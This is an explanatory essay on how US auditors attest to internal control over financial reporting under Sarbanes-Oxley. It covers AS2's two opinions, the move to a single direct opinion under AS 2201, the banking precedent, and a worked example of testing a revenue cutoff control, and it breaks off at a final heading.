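# Auditing Management's Assessment of Internal Control, or Auditing the Controls Themselves

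## What the law asked auditors to attest to

Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of procedures a company uses to give reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, managers of US public companies must publish a yearly assessment of whether their ICFR works. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on the matter. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Act, writes the standards these auditors follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves those standards and makes the rules for the companies.

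When a company says its internal controls work, an auditor can check how the company reached that view, check whether the view is right, or set the view aside and examine the controls themselves. US regulators have already changed their minds once about which of these auditors should do. People who check AI developers' safety claims now face the same choice, with much less law to guide them.

### Process, conclusion and controls

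Suppose a company keeps nearly all its cash in one bank account. Every month a clerk compares the company's ledger with the bank's statement and lists the differences. A supervisor has to review and sign the list after investigating any unexplained differences. This reconciliation and review are the control, and nothing else in the company would catch a large error in the cash balance.

Before the annual report goes out, management has to find out whether this control works. Someone decides that cash is important enough to examine, writes down how the reconciliation is meant to run, pulls the lists for a few months, asks the supervisor what she did about a missing deposit in May, and weighs the answers. These steps make up the evaluation process. Management's assessment is the single sentence it then publishes, in which it states whether ICFR is effective at the end of the fiscal year.

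In ordinary English, "assessment" can mean either the work of evaluating something or the conclusion reached. In its *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), the SEC explained that the term refers to the conclusion management discloses, not to how well the process behind it worked.

The process, the conclusion and the controls will often be good or bad together, but they need not be:

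| What happens at the company | Evaluation process | Management's assessment | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor reviews every list; management tests a sample and reports "effective" | Sound | Right | Effective |
| The supervisor reviews every list; management tests nothing and reports "effective" | Unsound | Right | Effective |
| The supervisor skips some months; a reasonable sample misses them and management reports "effective" | Sound | Wrong | Not effective |
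| The supervisor signs without reading; management finds out and reports "not effective" | Sound | Right | Not effective |

An auditor who looked only at management's process would pass a company whose sample missed the months when controls failed. One who checked only whether management's conclusion was right would give the same favourable answer to a company with working controls and to a company that had admitted its controls were broken. One who examined only the controls would not discover that management had tested nothing and been lucky, which could matter a good deal the following year.

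### The yardstick and the vocabulary

Management has to judge whether its controls are effective against a recognised control framework, one that a body of experts has drawn up after public consultation. The usual choice in the United States is *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). The PCAOB's first standard for these audits, AS2, whose text appears in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), names the COSO framework as suitable and sets out the criteria any alternative would have to meet. A framework must be free from bias, relevant, precise enough to allow reasonably consistent measurement, and complete enough to omit nothing that would alter the conclusion. The COSO framework covers efficient operations and legal compliance as well as financial reporting. ICFR ordinarily includes only the controls over financial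 reporting, though an operational control counts if it materially affects the accounts.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard now in force, the auditor should use the same framework as management. If the two used different frameworks, they could disagree about the bank reconciliation even if they agreed about everything the supervisor did.

A control can be deficient in its design or in its operation. If the company's reconciliation procedure never told anyone to look into unexplained differences, the design would be deficient, and following the procedure perfectly would not help. If the procedure is fine but the supervisor signs lists without reading them, or lacks the training to understand them, the deficiency is in operation. The distinction matters when choosing what to examine, because someone reading the company's manual might spot a bad design but could not tell whether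 the supervisor reads the lists.

A deficiency is a material weakness only if it is serious enough, alone or together with others, that the company could fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement (an error big enough to matter to investors). AS2 set the threshold at "more than a remote likelihood", borrowing "remote" from an accounting rule on contingent losses, where it means that the chance is slight. The SEC's definition, proposed in 2006, uses "reasonable possibility" instead. On the accounting rule's scale the two phrases start at the same point, since anything more than remote is at least reasonably possible. Both thresholds are low, and neither requires anyone to show that an error has occurred, so a company can have a material weakness and correct accounts in the same year.

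One material weakness is enough to make ICFR ineffective, so the example had to stipulate that nothing else would catch an error in the cash balance. The reconciliation is a detective control, which finds errors after they happen. If the company also had a good preventive control, such as a rule that two people approve every payment, an auditor would have to ask whether that control made up for the failed reconciliation. Management assesses ICFR as of the last day of the fiscal year. If the supervisor read nothing until summer and then began reviewing the reconciliations properly, ICFR could still be effective at year-end, provided that the corrected control had run long enough for someone to test it.

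An audit aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. Controls depend on people, who misjudge things and get tired. Two people can collude, and a senior manager can override a control that binds everyone else. These limits remain whatever form the auditor's opinion takes.

An auditor can give an unqualified opinion, which expresses agreement without reservation, or an adverse opinion, which expresses the opposite conclusion. An auditor who cannot form a view disclaims an opinion, typically because of a scope limitation, which is a restriction on the evidence. For example, the company may have lost half the reconciliations or refused to hand them over. Which outcome applies depends on what the opinion is about. If the supervisor signs without reading and management admits it, an opinion on management's assessment would be unqualified because the admission is true, but a direct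 opinion, which states whether the controls themselves are effective, would be adverse.

### Two provisions with different objects

The relevant law is in two separate parts of the Act. Section 404, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, appears with the rules on what companies disclose. Under section 404(a), each annual report must contain a statement that management is responsible for adequate controls, and an assessment of their effectiveness at year end. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the ...". An attestation is an independent practitioner's report on a matter, or on a statement about it, for which someone else is responsible. Here the auditor is plainly attesting to a statement made by management. Section 404(b) also says the attestation may not be a separate engagement, so the firm that audits the accounts does this work too.

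Section 103 is about the PCAOB and the contents of its standards. Its clause (a)(2)(A)(iii), also in title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the PCAOB to make auditors describe in each report the scope of their testing of the company's controls, their findings, and any material weaknesses. Auditors must also evaluate whether the controls include accurate records of transactions, and whether they give reasonable assurance that the company records transactions properly and spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. The clause does not mention management's assessment and, read alone, would make sense even if management had published nothing.

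So section 404(b) concerns management's conclusion about the controls, while section 103 concerns the controls themselves. Section 103 cross-references section 404(b), describing the auditor's testing as "required by" it, but section 404(b) does not mention testing. Perhaps Congress assumed that nobody could attest to a conclusion about controls without testing them, or perhaps the drafting was loose.

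Neither provision asks for an opinion on the evaluation process, but many companies wanted the auditor's work to stop there. The PCAOB received 189 comment letters on its October 2003 draft of AS2 and responded in *Background and Basis for Conclusions*, an appendix to the final standard. Most of the opposition came from companies. Some wanted auditors to evaluate only management's process and the testing that management and its internal auditors had already done. Others accepted that auditors would need to test a few controls directly, but far fewer than the draft required. They argued that anything more went beyond what Congress intended and would make companies pay twice for the same work. They also cited the word "attest", which they took to mean something less extensive than an audit.

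The PCAOB answered that an auditor who only reviewed management's work could not be sure enough that management's conclusion was correct. The auditor had to evaluate management's process to see whether the conclusion had a proper basis, and test the controls to see whether it was true. The PCAOB also argued that readers who see an auditor's name next to a statement that controls are effective will assume the auditor tested them. If the auditor did not, readers get less assurance than they think. Existing attestation standards already provided for an "examination" that gave a high level of assurance, so attesting to management's assessment and auditing ICFR were the same service.

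The PCAOB had the stronger argument from the statute's text. An audit of management's process alone satisfies section 404(b) only if "assessment" means that process, and even then section 103's requirement for findings from the auditor's own testing would have very little effect. The companies' argument about the amount of testing was stronger, since neither section specifies how many controls an auditor must test or how far the auditor may rely on tests run by others. Most of the cost depends on those two things. Nearly all the investors and auditors who wrote in supported the broader scope, though the auditors' support should count for somewhat less because they would be paid for the extra work.

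Other commenters followed the wording of both sections and read the Act as calling for two opinions, one on management's assessment under section 404 and one on the controls under section 103. Two opinions may not give the reader more information than one, and banks had some experience with this question.

### The banking precedent

Congress had imposed a similar requirement on banks a decade earlier, in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). A bank's chief executive and its chief financial or accounting officer sign a report that includes an assessment of the bank's controls over financial reporting. The bank's independent accountant must then "attest to, and report separately on, the assertions of the institution's management". The provision, now in title 12 of the U.S. Code, applied to fiscal years beginning after December 31, 1992. It exempts institutions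 with assets under $150 million and allows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to raise that threshold.

The wording is close to that of section 404(b), but it makes even clearer that the attestation concerns management's statements, because it refers to management's "assertions". In the same provision, Congress tied the accountant's task to management's assertions only for controls. For the bank's financial statements, the accountant determines whether they are fairly presented. For compliance with designated banking laws, the original text had the accountant apply procedures agreed with the FDIC to "objectively determine" how far the bank complied, a requirement that Congress repealed in 1996.

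This mattered less in practice than one might expect. FDICIA left the method to the profession's general attestation standards. According to the PCAOB, those standards let the accountant state either that management's assertion about the controls was fairly stated or directly that the controls were effective. They allowed either opinion because the work was the same.

Whether management asserts that the controls are effective or ineffective, the accuracy of the assertion depends on whether a material weakness exists. The accountant therefore needs the same evidence to give an opinion on the assertion as to give one on the controls themselves. That evidence does not show whether management assessed the controls properly, however, because a company that tested nothing could still make a correct assertion by guessing.

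Equivalence on paper also did not guarantee that accountants did the work themselves. Federal bank regulators told the PCAOB that in their experience under FDICIA, auditors tended to rely too heavily on what management and others had done, which made their opinions less independent. The same regulators called the PCAOB's draft a significant improvement on the existing attestation standard. They were reporting an impression and gave no count of cases, but they had watched the arrangement for ten years and had no fees at stake. Their experience suggests that what an auditor signs may matter less than how much of the evidence the auditor gathers first-hand.

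### From 2002 to today

- 2002: Congress passes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with sections 103 and 404.
- 2004: The PCAOB replaces the profession's attestation standard with AS2, under which auditors give two opinions, one on management's assessment and one on the controls.
- 2007: The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), or AS5, supersedes AS2 for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, and a single direct opinion on the controls remains.
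- Today: AS5 is still in force under the number AS 2201, which the PCAOB gave it when it reorganised its standards. Small amendments take effect on December 15, 2026.

The number of companies that need the opinion has also changed. Congress exempted smaller companies from section 404(b) in 2010 and "emerging growth" companies, a class of recently listed firms, in 2012. On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Goodwin Procter's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the proposal would raise the threshold for the top category of company from $700 million to $2 billion of public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) and exempt every company below that category from the auditor's attestation. The SEC estimates that 19.2% of some 6,000 domestic filers, with 93.5% of the total float, would still need one, according to the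 National Law Review. The SEC can attempt this by rule because the 2010 exemption uses categories that the SEC itself defines. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, doubts that Congress gave the SEC authority for so large a change. Management's own duty to assess its controls, under section 404(a), has no such exemption.

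## The 2004 standard: examining management's process and giving two opinions

AS2, set out in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), applied to larger US companies for fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2004. It required auditors to evaluate management's process and test the controls before giving the two opinions.

AS2 required the same amount of work for both opinions. Before giving either one, the auditor needed reasonable assurance that the company had no material weaknesses at year-end, so the work on management's process did not simply support the opinion on the assessment, with the tests of controls supporting the opinion on the controls.

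### What management had to show

The auditor could complete the audit only if management had accepted responsibility for ICFR, evaluated it against a suitable framework, supported the evaluation with sufficient evidence, and put its conclusion in writing. AS2 also listed eight elements for the auditor to look for in management's evaluation process.

In the earlier example of a company whose cash balance depends on a clerk's monthly bank reconciliation and a supervisor's review of it, the auditor would ask how management had chosen the controls to test. Those controls had to cover every significant account and every relevant assertion about it. An assertion is a claim that a figure in the accounts implies. The cash figure, for example, implies that the money exists and that the company owns it. Management also had to consider controls that affect many accounts, such as antifraud programmes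 and controls over the accounting software and the procedures for closing the books. If the company had a branch with its own records, management had to decide whether to include it.

Management then had to judge whether the reconciliation would catch an error if everyone followed the procedure, and whether people did follow it. Asking the supervisor was not enough. Management could have internal auditors or hired outsiders pull the signed lists. It could also use self-assessment, in which the people who perform a control test it themselves. Under AS2, self-assessment could support management's conclusion, but auditors were not to use it as evidence, because people are not objective about their own work. An auditor might therefore find management's process adequate and still get very little usable evidence from it.

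For each problem the tests turned up, management had to weigh how likely it was to let an error through, how large the error might be and whether another control would catch it, and had to tell the auditor what it found. The auditor also checked whether the findings supported management's conclusion. If three of the six lists in management's own sample were unsigned and management still reported "effective", an auditor could spot the fault in the process without testing any controls.

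Under AS2, management's files had to describe the design of the controls, how transactions start and move through the books, where an error or fraud could enter, who performs the antifraud controls, and what the tests showed. The standard did not prescribe a form, so flowcharts, manuals and job descriptions were all acceptable, and a small company could document less than a large one.

The PCAOB's *Proposed Auditing Standard* (2003), a briefing paper on the draft, gave several reasons for starting with management's process. Evaluating the process would show the auditor that management had a basis for its conclusion, explain how the controls worked, help with planning, and supply some of the evidence. The better management's work was, the less the auditor would need to do. Most of these reasons support reading management's files, and only the first concerns whether management had done its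 job.

The list guided companies as well as auditors. In a letter to the SEC, the accounting firm Deloitte (2006) reported that many companies had built their evaluation processes around these paragraphs of AS2 because managers had no guidance of their own. Deloitte considered the elements sound, but relying on them meant that managers were designing their work around what their auditors would look for.

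### Why management could not use the auditor's tests

AS2 barred management from basing any part of its assessment on the auditor's procedures, and management had to confirm in writing that it had not done so. The standard gave no reason alongside the rule, but one follows from its independence principles, under which an auditor may not act as management or audit the auditor's own work. If management tested nothing, waited for the auditor to examine the supervisor's lists, and then announced that the control worked, the auditor would be attesting to a conclusion drawn from the auditor's own tests. Investors would think that management and the auditor had each examined the control and agreed, when only the auditor had examined it.

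*Auditing Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2004), a set of PCAOB staff answers to questions about AS2, applied the same idea to errors in draft accounts. It said that a company must have effective controls on its own, so an error that the auditor catches does not count in the controls' favour. One example is the checklist of required disclosures that accounting firms prepare. A company can take a blank checklist from its auditor and fill it in. But if it asks the auditor to fill it in, and the auditor discovers that a material disclosure is missing, the omission is a strong indicator of a material weakness.

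The auditor could rely on work done by the company, especially by its internal auditors, as long as the auditor's own work supplied the principal evidence for the opinion. Management could not rely on the auditor's work at all, so the two would often test the same control separately. Companies had complained about this duplication when they commented on the draft. The ban mattered mainly for favourable conclusions, because management had to disclose every material weakness that existed at year-end, including any the auditor had found.

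### When the process fell short

In one case from the previous section, the supervisor reviewed every list, but management tested nothing and reported "effective", which was right by luck. One might expect the auditor to reject management's assessment and approve the controls.

The PCAOB's staff considered this possibility in June 2004 and ruled it out. If management had skipped the required testing or documentation, the auditor had to notify management and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) in writing and disclaim an opinion. The auditor could not issue an adverse opinion on the controls instead. Because SEC rules required management to do the work, a deliberate refusal might also trigger the auditor's separate duties concerning illegal acts by clients.

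AS2 classed an inadequate process as a scope limitation, which does not fit this example very well. The auditor can still examine the lists and question the supervisor, and may have all the evidence needed for a direct opinion. AS2 required the auditor to withhold that opinion anyway. This looks more like a penalty for management than a response to missing evidence, and it also hurt investors, who did not learn that the controls worked.

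The rule makes some sense on the standard's own terms. The COSO framework treats monitoring, meaning a company's checks on whether its controls still work, as one component of internal control, so a management that checks nothing may have a gap in its controls as well as in its process. AS2 similarly treated inadequate documentation as a control deficiency, which the auditor had to grade like any other and which could amount to a material weakness. The auditor could also find that inadequate documentation was a scope limitation. Depending on its seriousness and the auditor's judgment, it could therefore lead to an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or no change at all.

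The standard was also slightly inconsistent about the consequences of an inadequate process. Paragraph 21 required a disclaimer whenever management had not met its responsibilities. Paragraph 174 required the auditor to modify the opinion for a scope limitation, and the general rules on scope limitations sometimes permitted a qualified opinion, in which the auditor agrees "except for" a named matter. If management itself had imposed the restriction, those rules allowed only a disclaimer or withdrawal. Management that decides not to test has arguably imposed a restriction, and if so, the two paragraphs are consistent for a company that did no testing. It is less clear which opinion was required when management's process covered every account but one.

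### One company, six reports

Every full report under AS2 contained both opinions. In the opinion on the assessment, the auditor stated whether management's conclusion was "fairly stated, in all material respects". The PCAOB's *Illustrative Reports on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, an appendix to the standard, supplied model wording for most of the situations an auditor might meet. At the company with the bank reconciliation, the combinations would run as follows:

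| What happens at the company | Management's assessment | Opinion on the assessment | Direct opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor reviews every list; management tests a sample | Effective | Unqualified | Unqualified |
| The supervisor signs without reading; management finds out and admits it | Not effective | Unqualified | Adverse |
| The supervisor skips some months; management's sample misses them, but the auditor finds them | Effective | Adverse | Adverse |
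| The supervisor reviews every list; management tests nothing | Effective | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Management refuses to let the auditor see the lists | Effective | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| Nobody reviews the lists until a new procedure starts on December 20 | Effective | Qualified | Qualified |

The report in the second row is the odd one, because the auditor would write that management fairly stated its assessment that ICFR is not effective, and then that ICFR is not effective. The auditor might well give a clean opinion on the financial statements too, having made up for the ineffective control by checking the cash balance directly with the bank. AS2 allowed the auditor to combine all three opinions in one report. A hurried reader would find two favourable opinions and one adverse opinion about a company whose only control over cash does not work.

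The PCAOB's staff explained that the auditor had to test controls over all the significant accounts even if management had reported that ICFR was ineffective, and even after finding a material weakness. The audit was supposed to identify every material weakness, and one might conceal another. Deloitte objected that some companies had so many severe weaknesses that finishing the work gave investors no new information. It wanted auditors to be free to stop and give an adverse opinion, whereas AS2 required a disclaimer if the work was incomplete. Deloitte's proposal is sensible for such companies, but it would also let management avoid a search for further weaknesses by admitting to some.

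In the third row, management and the auditor disagree. The auditor had to describe the skipped reviews in its report, disclose there that management had not identified them as a material weakness, and tell the audit committee the same thing in writing. AS2 also required the auditor to report material weaknesses to management before issuing the audit report, so management could still change its conclusion to "not effective", which would move the company into the second row. The rules forbade management to report "effective" when a material weakness existed, so it had good reason to change its conclusion unless it thought the auditor was wrong.

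The fourth and fifth rows end in the same pair of disclaimers for different reasons. In the fifth, the auditor actually lacks evidence. Management's refusal to sign the written representations that AS2 required, including one that it had not used the auditor's tests in its assessment, counted as the same kind of restriction. If the auditor had found a material weakness before disclaiming an opinion, the report still had to describe it.

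The sixth row adapts a model report from the PCAOB about a company that replaced a faulty system for recording cash receipts on December 20, eleven days before year-end. Management believed the problem was solved. The auditor had no grounds to disagree but had not seen the new system run long enough to agree, so it qualified both opinions "except for" whatever more evidence might have revealed. The difficulty is worse for the bank reconciliation, because a monthly control that starts on December 20 will have run at most once by year-end.

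### What the opinion on the assessment added

Management's public conclusion had to be plain. Under AS2, management could not write that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that ICFR was ineffective. It also could not use a phrase as subjective as "very effective internal control", on which competent people could not be expected to agree.

Scope limitations aside, management's conclusion and the auditor's direct opinion are each either "effective" or "not effective". The opinion on the assessment is unqualified when the two match and adverse when they differ, so anyone who knows both can work out that opinion without reading it, as the first three rows of the table show. Scope limitations hardly change this, because in the model reports they affect the auditor's two opinions in the same way.

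The argument also works in the other direction. A reader who knows that management reported "effective", and that the auditor found this fairly stated, can infer that the auditor thinks the controls are effective. So the argument shows that one of the two opinions is redundant, but not which one. Keeping the direct opinion therefore needs a separate reason. The obvious one is that it is easier to read, since it tells the reader whether the controls are effective without having to be combined with management's answer.

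The inference is this simple only because an auditor who found a material weakness could not give a qualified opinion. The profession's earlier standard had allowed the auditor to conclude either that ICFR was ineffective or that it was effective "except for" the weakness. When the PCAOB proposed to abolish the second option, commenters split. A large number agreed with the change, and some of them argued that a qualified opinion would create two grades of material weakness, those that were really material and those that were not. The PCAOB said it abolished the option mainly because SEC staff would accept only an adverse conclusion from management in the same situation. If auditors could still have given a qualified opinion when management could not, management might have reported "not effective" and the auditor "effective except for the reconciliation", leaving it unclear whether they agreed.

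The most interesting exception arose when management and the auditor both reported "not effective" but for different reasons. Suppose management discloses the unread reconciliations, but the auditor also finds that any employee can add a fictitious worker to the payroll. Management's conclusion is correct, but its list of weaknesses is incomplete. Does the auditor still give an unqualified opinion on management's assessment?

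AS2 did not settle this. In the PCAOB's model report for ineffective controls, the opinion covers only management's assessment that the company "did not maintain" effective ICFR, and leaving out the payroll problem does not make that assessment false. But AS2 also directed the auditor to evaluate whether management had properly disclosed the material weaknesses. In a June 2006 speech, *Remarks of Chief Auditor Thomas Ray*, the PCAOB's chief auditor described the opinion as covering management's descriptions of any material weaknesses as well as its statements about effectiveness. On that view, an assessment with an incomplete list of weaknesses might not be fairly stated even though its conclusion was correct.

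The choice between these readings would mainly have changed the wording of the opinion on the assessment. Investors would have learned of the payroll problem either way, because the auditor's report had to describe every material weakness the auditor had identified and make clear whether management had included it.

Events after year-end are a further exception. Suppose that in February, before signing the report, the auditor learns of something that undermines the conclusion about ICFR on December 31. AS2 required an adverse direct opinion, and also an adverse opinion on the assessment if management's report did not deal with the event appropriately. Usually management would have reported "effective", and the reader could infer the opinion on the assessment as before. But if management had already reported "not effective" because of the reconciliations, the opinion on the assessment would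 depend on how its report treated the new event, and the reader could not infer that opinion from the two conclusions alone. This passage is the best support in AS2 for Ray's broader view, though the standard did not apply it to an ordinary incomplete list.

Management's report could also be faulty for reasons unrelated to whether the controls worked, such as relying on an unsuitable framework or failing to accept responsibility for ICFR. In these cases too, the auditor would explain the problem, since AS2 required at least an explanatory paragraph.

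The standard has no model report for the case where management reports "not effective" but the auditor thinks the controls are effective. This could happen if a cautious finance director graded a minor deficiency as a material weakness. By the same logic, the auditor would give an adverse opinion on the assessment, because management's conclusion was too harsh, and an unqualified opinion on the controls. It is hard to imagine management insisting on its conclusion after the auditor had explained the disagreement.

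Readers could learn hardly anything about management's process from the content of either opinion. But if the auditor gave opinions at all, they could infer that it had found the process at least adequate, because a management that failed in its duties was supposed to receive a disclaimer. This was a low threshold, and a company that barely met it got the same report as one with an excellent process.

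### How the PCAOB arrived at two opinions

The October 2003 draft was more complicated. According to the PCAOB, the auditor would normally give an opinion on management's assessment but could choose to give a direct opinion instead, because the work was the same. If the opinion was going to be anything other than unqualified, it had to be direct.

The PCAOB was concerned about the case in the second row of the table, where management admits its controls are ineffective. It worried that if the auditor responded only that this admission was fairly stated, readers might not understand what the auditor had found. Under the draft, the auditor would simply have reported that ICFR was not effective.

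Some commenters liked the design. Several objected that readers would wonder why the form of the opinion changed from one company to another. They wanted every report to follow the same pattern but disagreed on what it should be. Several auditors recommended a direct opinion in every case because they thought it would convey most clearly what the audit had covered. Others read sections 404 and 103 as each calling for its own opinion, and wanted both in every report.

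The PCAOB maintained that its draft was appropriate but adopted two opinions as a better approach that balanced the different parties' concerns. It argued that two opinions matched the scope of the audit and made reports more consistent and easier to understand. The first two reasons would have supported a direct opinion in every report equally well. The third is doubtful for companies with ineffective controls, because the final standard brought back the sentence that the draft had tried to keep from readers. The final standard also put a direct opinion beside that sentence, which removes the ambiguity but leaves readers to reconcile the two. Two opinions probably appealed to the PCAOB mainly because they satisfied both readings of the statute.

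The controversy over the form of the opinion seems to have been brief. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004), issued that June, reports that the SEC received 31 comment letters on the final text. Companies generally opposed the standard, while accounting firms and professional associations supported it. The SEC's summary of the letters covers management's time, consultants' and auditors' fees, and requests for more guidance or delay, but mentions no objection to having two opinions.

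### An opinion on the conclusion, not the process

Under AS2, the auditor gave one opinion on management's assessment and another on the controls. The first opinion concerned what management reported about its controls. The auditor evaluated management's process as one step towards both opinions, but gave no separate opinion on the quality of that process. People often mistakenly describe the first opinion as an opinion on the process.

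Ray told the 2006 conference that some people still mistakenly believed auditors were giving an opinion on management's process, and that this was probably causing unnecessary work. In Ray's view, the auditor only needed to establish that the process was complete enough to support management's conclusion and that the results of management's testing were consistent with that conclusion. At its most basic, this meant obtaining management's documentation, reading it and discussing it with management. The auditor did not have to retest the items management had tested. A summary that management had written for its own directors, together with a short memorandum from the auditor, could be a sufficient record. Ray was expressing a personal view, not the PCAOB's, and did not estimate how much work the misunderstanding had caused.

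The official texts had encouraged the confusion. The SEC explained in 2007 that by "assessment" it had meant management's conclusion, but AS2 used the word for both the conclusion and the process of reaching it. The auditor gave an opinion on whether management's assessment was fairly stated, which can only refer to the conclusion. But the auditor also had to consider the adequacy of the assessment "performed by management", which must mean the process. Investors could not have known that the standard audit report switched between these meanings too. It began by saying that the auditor had "audited management's assessment", meaning the conclusion, and then listed "evaluating management's assessment", meaning the process, as a step in the audit.

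The SEC's approval order was no clearer. It said the auditor must "attest on two items", then listed the duties to evaluate management's process and to test the controls, and only then set out the two opinions. A quick reader would match the first duty with the first opinion. The PCAOB's briefing paper was meant to prevent this misunderstanding, but it said the auditor's conclusion would concern whether the controls were effective, "not just" whether management's process was adequate, which suggests that it would concern both.

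The PCAOB's staff could have cleared this up early, in their answers of June 2004. They were asked whether an auditor could reject management's assessment for lack of testing while approving the controls. That question makes sense only if the opinion on the assessment is a grade for management's process. The staff correctly replied that the auditor had to disclaim, but they did not add that the question rested on a mistake about what the opinion covered.

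In September 2006 the PCAOB's chairman, Mark Olson, told a congressional committee that the board would consider removing "any suggestion" that auditors needed to evaluate management's process. Two committees of the American Bar Association (2006) replied in a letter to the SEC that AS2 actually required this evaluation, since paragraph 40 told the auditor to "obtain an understanding of, and evaluate" the process. They agreed with Ray that the confusion might have led auditors to do unnecessary work, and added that it had made managers more anxious about their own processes and paperwork.

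The committees were right that AS2 required an evaluation of management's process, and Ray's speech acknowledged this. Ray and the committees differed over how far the text was to blame for the extra work. An auditor who understood what the opinion covered still had to look for eight elements in the process, and could give no opinion at all if the process was inadequate. With the opinion at stake, reading management's file and discussing it might not have felt like enough. Some of the extra work probably came from caution, which a speech about the meaning of the opinion would not remove.

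The committees' other argument was weaker. They thought it an "inescapable conclusion" that the work behind the two opinions must differ meaningfully, since otherwise AS2 would have required only one. This is a reasonable way to read a legal text, because lawyers assume that a drafter who asks for two things wants two different things. But under paragraph 19 of AS2, as the committees themselves pointed out, the work was the same, and the PCAOB had added the second opinion to settle a dispute about the form of the report, without claiming that it needed different evidence. The committees allowed for this possibility, writing that if the PCAOB really believed the work was the same, it should consider dropping one of the opinions. They thought either one would do.

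## How an auditor tests controls directly

Since 2007 the auditor has given one opinion on ICFR, on whether the controls are effective. The PCAOB sets this as the audit's objective in AS 2201, though it still describes the engagement as an audit of management's assessment. The auditor starts from the financial statements and works down to individual controls, but does not have to test every control or search for deficiencies that, even combined, would not amount to a material weakness.

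The amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 do not change this method. They revise the paragraph on planning and add a new paragraph after the one on what an auditor learns once the report is out. The PCAOB's new quality control standard for audit firms takes effect the same day. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that the SEC gave that standard final approval in early November.

A hypothetical company makes industrial pumps. It sends out 12,000 invoices a year, totaling $480 million, and its fiscal year ends on December 31. Customers take ownership when a pump reaches them, up to a week after it leaves the factory, so the company should record each sale on delivery. An error of $2 million in revenue would matter to investors. These figures and the sample sizes below are invented. AS 2201's only guidance on how much to test is the principle that more testing produces more evidence.

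### From the accounts down to one control

Before looking at any particular account, the auditor considers controls that affect the whole company, such as the audit committee's oversight and safeguards against senior managers overriding the rules. The auditor must always evaluate the procedures for closing the books and top management's attitude to controls. At the pump company, the auditor learns that sales managers earn bonuses on quarterly revenue, which could tempt them to inflate it. Controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error, so the auditor has reason to look closely at revenue near the end of each quarter.

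Revenue is a significant account here because it is large, comes from thousands of separate sales, and affects the bonuses of people who could inflate it. The auditor then asks what could go wrong. Some customers might not exist, or the company might charge out-of-date prices or record a sale in the wrong year. For example, a pump that leaves the factory on December 29 and arrives on January 3 is next year's sale, so if the company records it in December, this year's revenue is too high.

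To find out where that error could enter, the auditor does a walkthrough, which means following a single order from the sales desk through the warehouse, the carrier and the billing department to the ledger, using the same documents and software that the staff use. At each stage the auditor asks employees what they are supposed to do and what happens when something is missing. The auditor learns that the software lets a billing clerk post an invoice as soon as the truck leaves, although the clerk is supposed to match the invoice to a signed delivery note first. The clerk also mentions that the last week of a quarter is always a bit rushed.

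Two controls address the risk of recording revenue too early. A clerk matches invoices to delivery notes, and the controller, who runs the accounting department, compares revenue with the budget each month and investigates any gap above 10%. Monthly revenue averages $40 million, so the controller could ignore a gap of nearly $4 million, about twice the amount that matters. The auditor selects the matching for testing because it could cover the risk alone if it works, while the review could not. If the review had been precise enough to catch a $2 million error, the auditor could have tested it instead.

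### Testing the matching

The auditor first tests the design by asking whether the control would work if a competent person with the necessary authority followed it. The walkthrough usually provides enough evidence for this. The clerk's instructions are to hold any invoice without a signed delivery note, which would prevent the company from recording revenue early, so the design is sound. If the instructions had let the clerk accept the warehouse's shipping record instead, the control would have failed at this stage.

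The auditor then tests whether the control works in practice. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. The auditor talks to the clerk, watches the work for an afternoon, then picks 25 invoices from across the year and independently compares their dates with those on the delivery notes. A riskier control requires more evidence. A handful of invoices would not be enough here, because the control depends on a person, runs dozens of times a day and protects an account that people have a motive to inflate.

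For two of the 25 invoices, the clerk had not waited for the delivery note. Both failures fell in the last week of a quarter, so the auditor tests further, even though a control can have some failures and still be effective, and 8% might look tolerable. The auditor draws 15 more invoices from quarter-end weeks and finds that the control failed for five of them. The clerk explains that a sales manager had asked for early posting.

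### Grading the failure

The auditor now has a deficiency in operation and must decide whether it amounts to a material weakness. In the extra sample, the matching failed a third of the time, in the weeks when people had the most reason to want it to fail. The company invoiced $12 million in the last week of December, so those sales could overstate revenue by at most that amount. Applying the one-third failure rate gives $4 million. Some of those pumps will have arrived before year-end, so the likely error is smaller, but it could easily exceed $2 million.

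The controller's review is too imprecise to make up for this, so the auditor concludes that the company has a material weakness. AS 2201 does not require a calculated probability, and another auditor might weigh the same facts somewhat differently, but a less severe classification would be hard to defend.

The sales manager's request could matter too, because AS 2201 lists fraud of any size by senior management as an indicator of a material weakness. If the sales manager belongs to senior management and knew the rule, the problem is more serious than a clerk's haste. The other indicators are a restatement of earlier accounts to correct a material error, a material error that the auditor catches and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee.

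For the audit of the accounts, the auditor checks every invoice from the last week of December against the carrier's records. Suppose the auditor finds $600,000 of revenue recorded too early, and the company corrects it. The opinion on the accounts can then be unqualified. The direct opinion on ICFR is still adverse, because the controls could have missed a much larger error.

Suppose instead that the controller had compared every late-December invoice with the carrier's records, and the auditor had tested this check and found that it worked. The check would probably have caught a $2 million error. The clerk's failures would have been the same, but they would have counted as a lesser deficiency, which the auditor would have reported to management in writing, and the auditor's public opinion would have been unqualified.

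### What the auditor still needs from management

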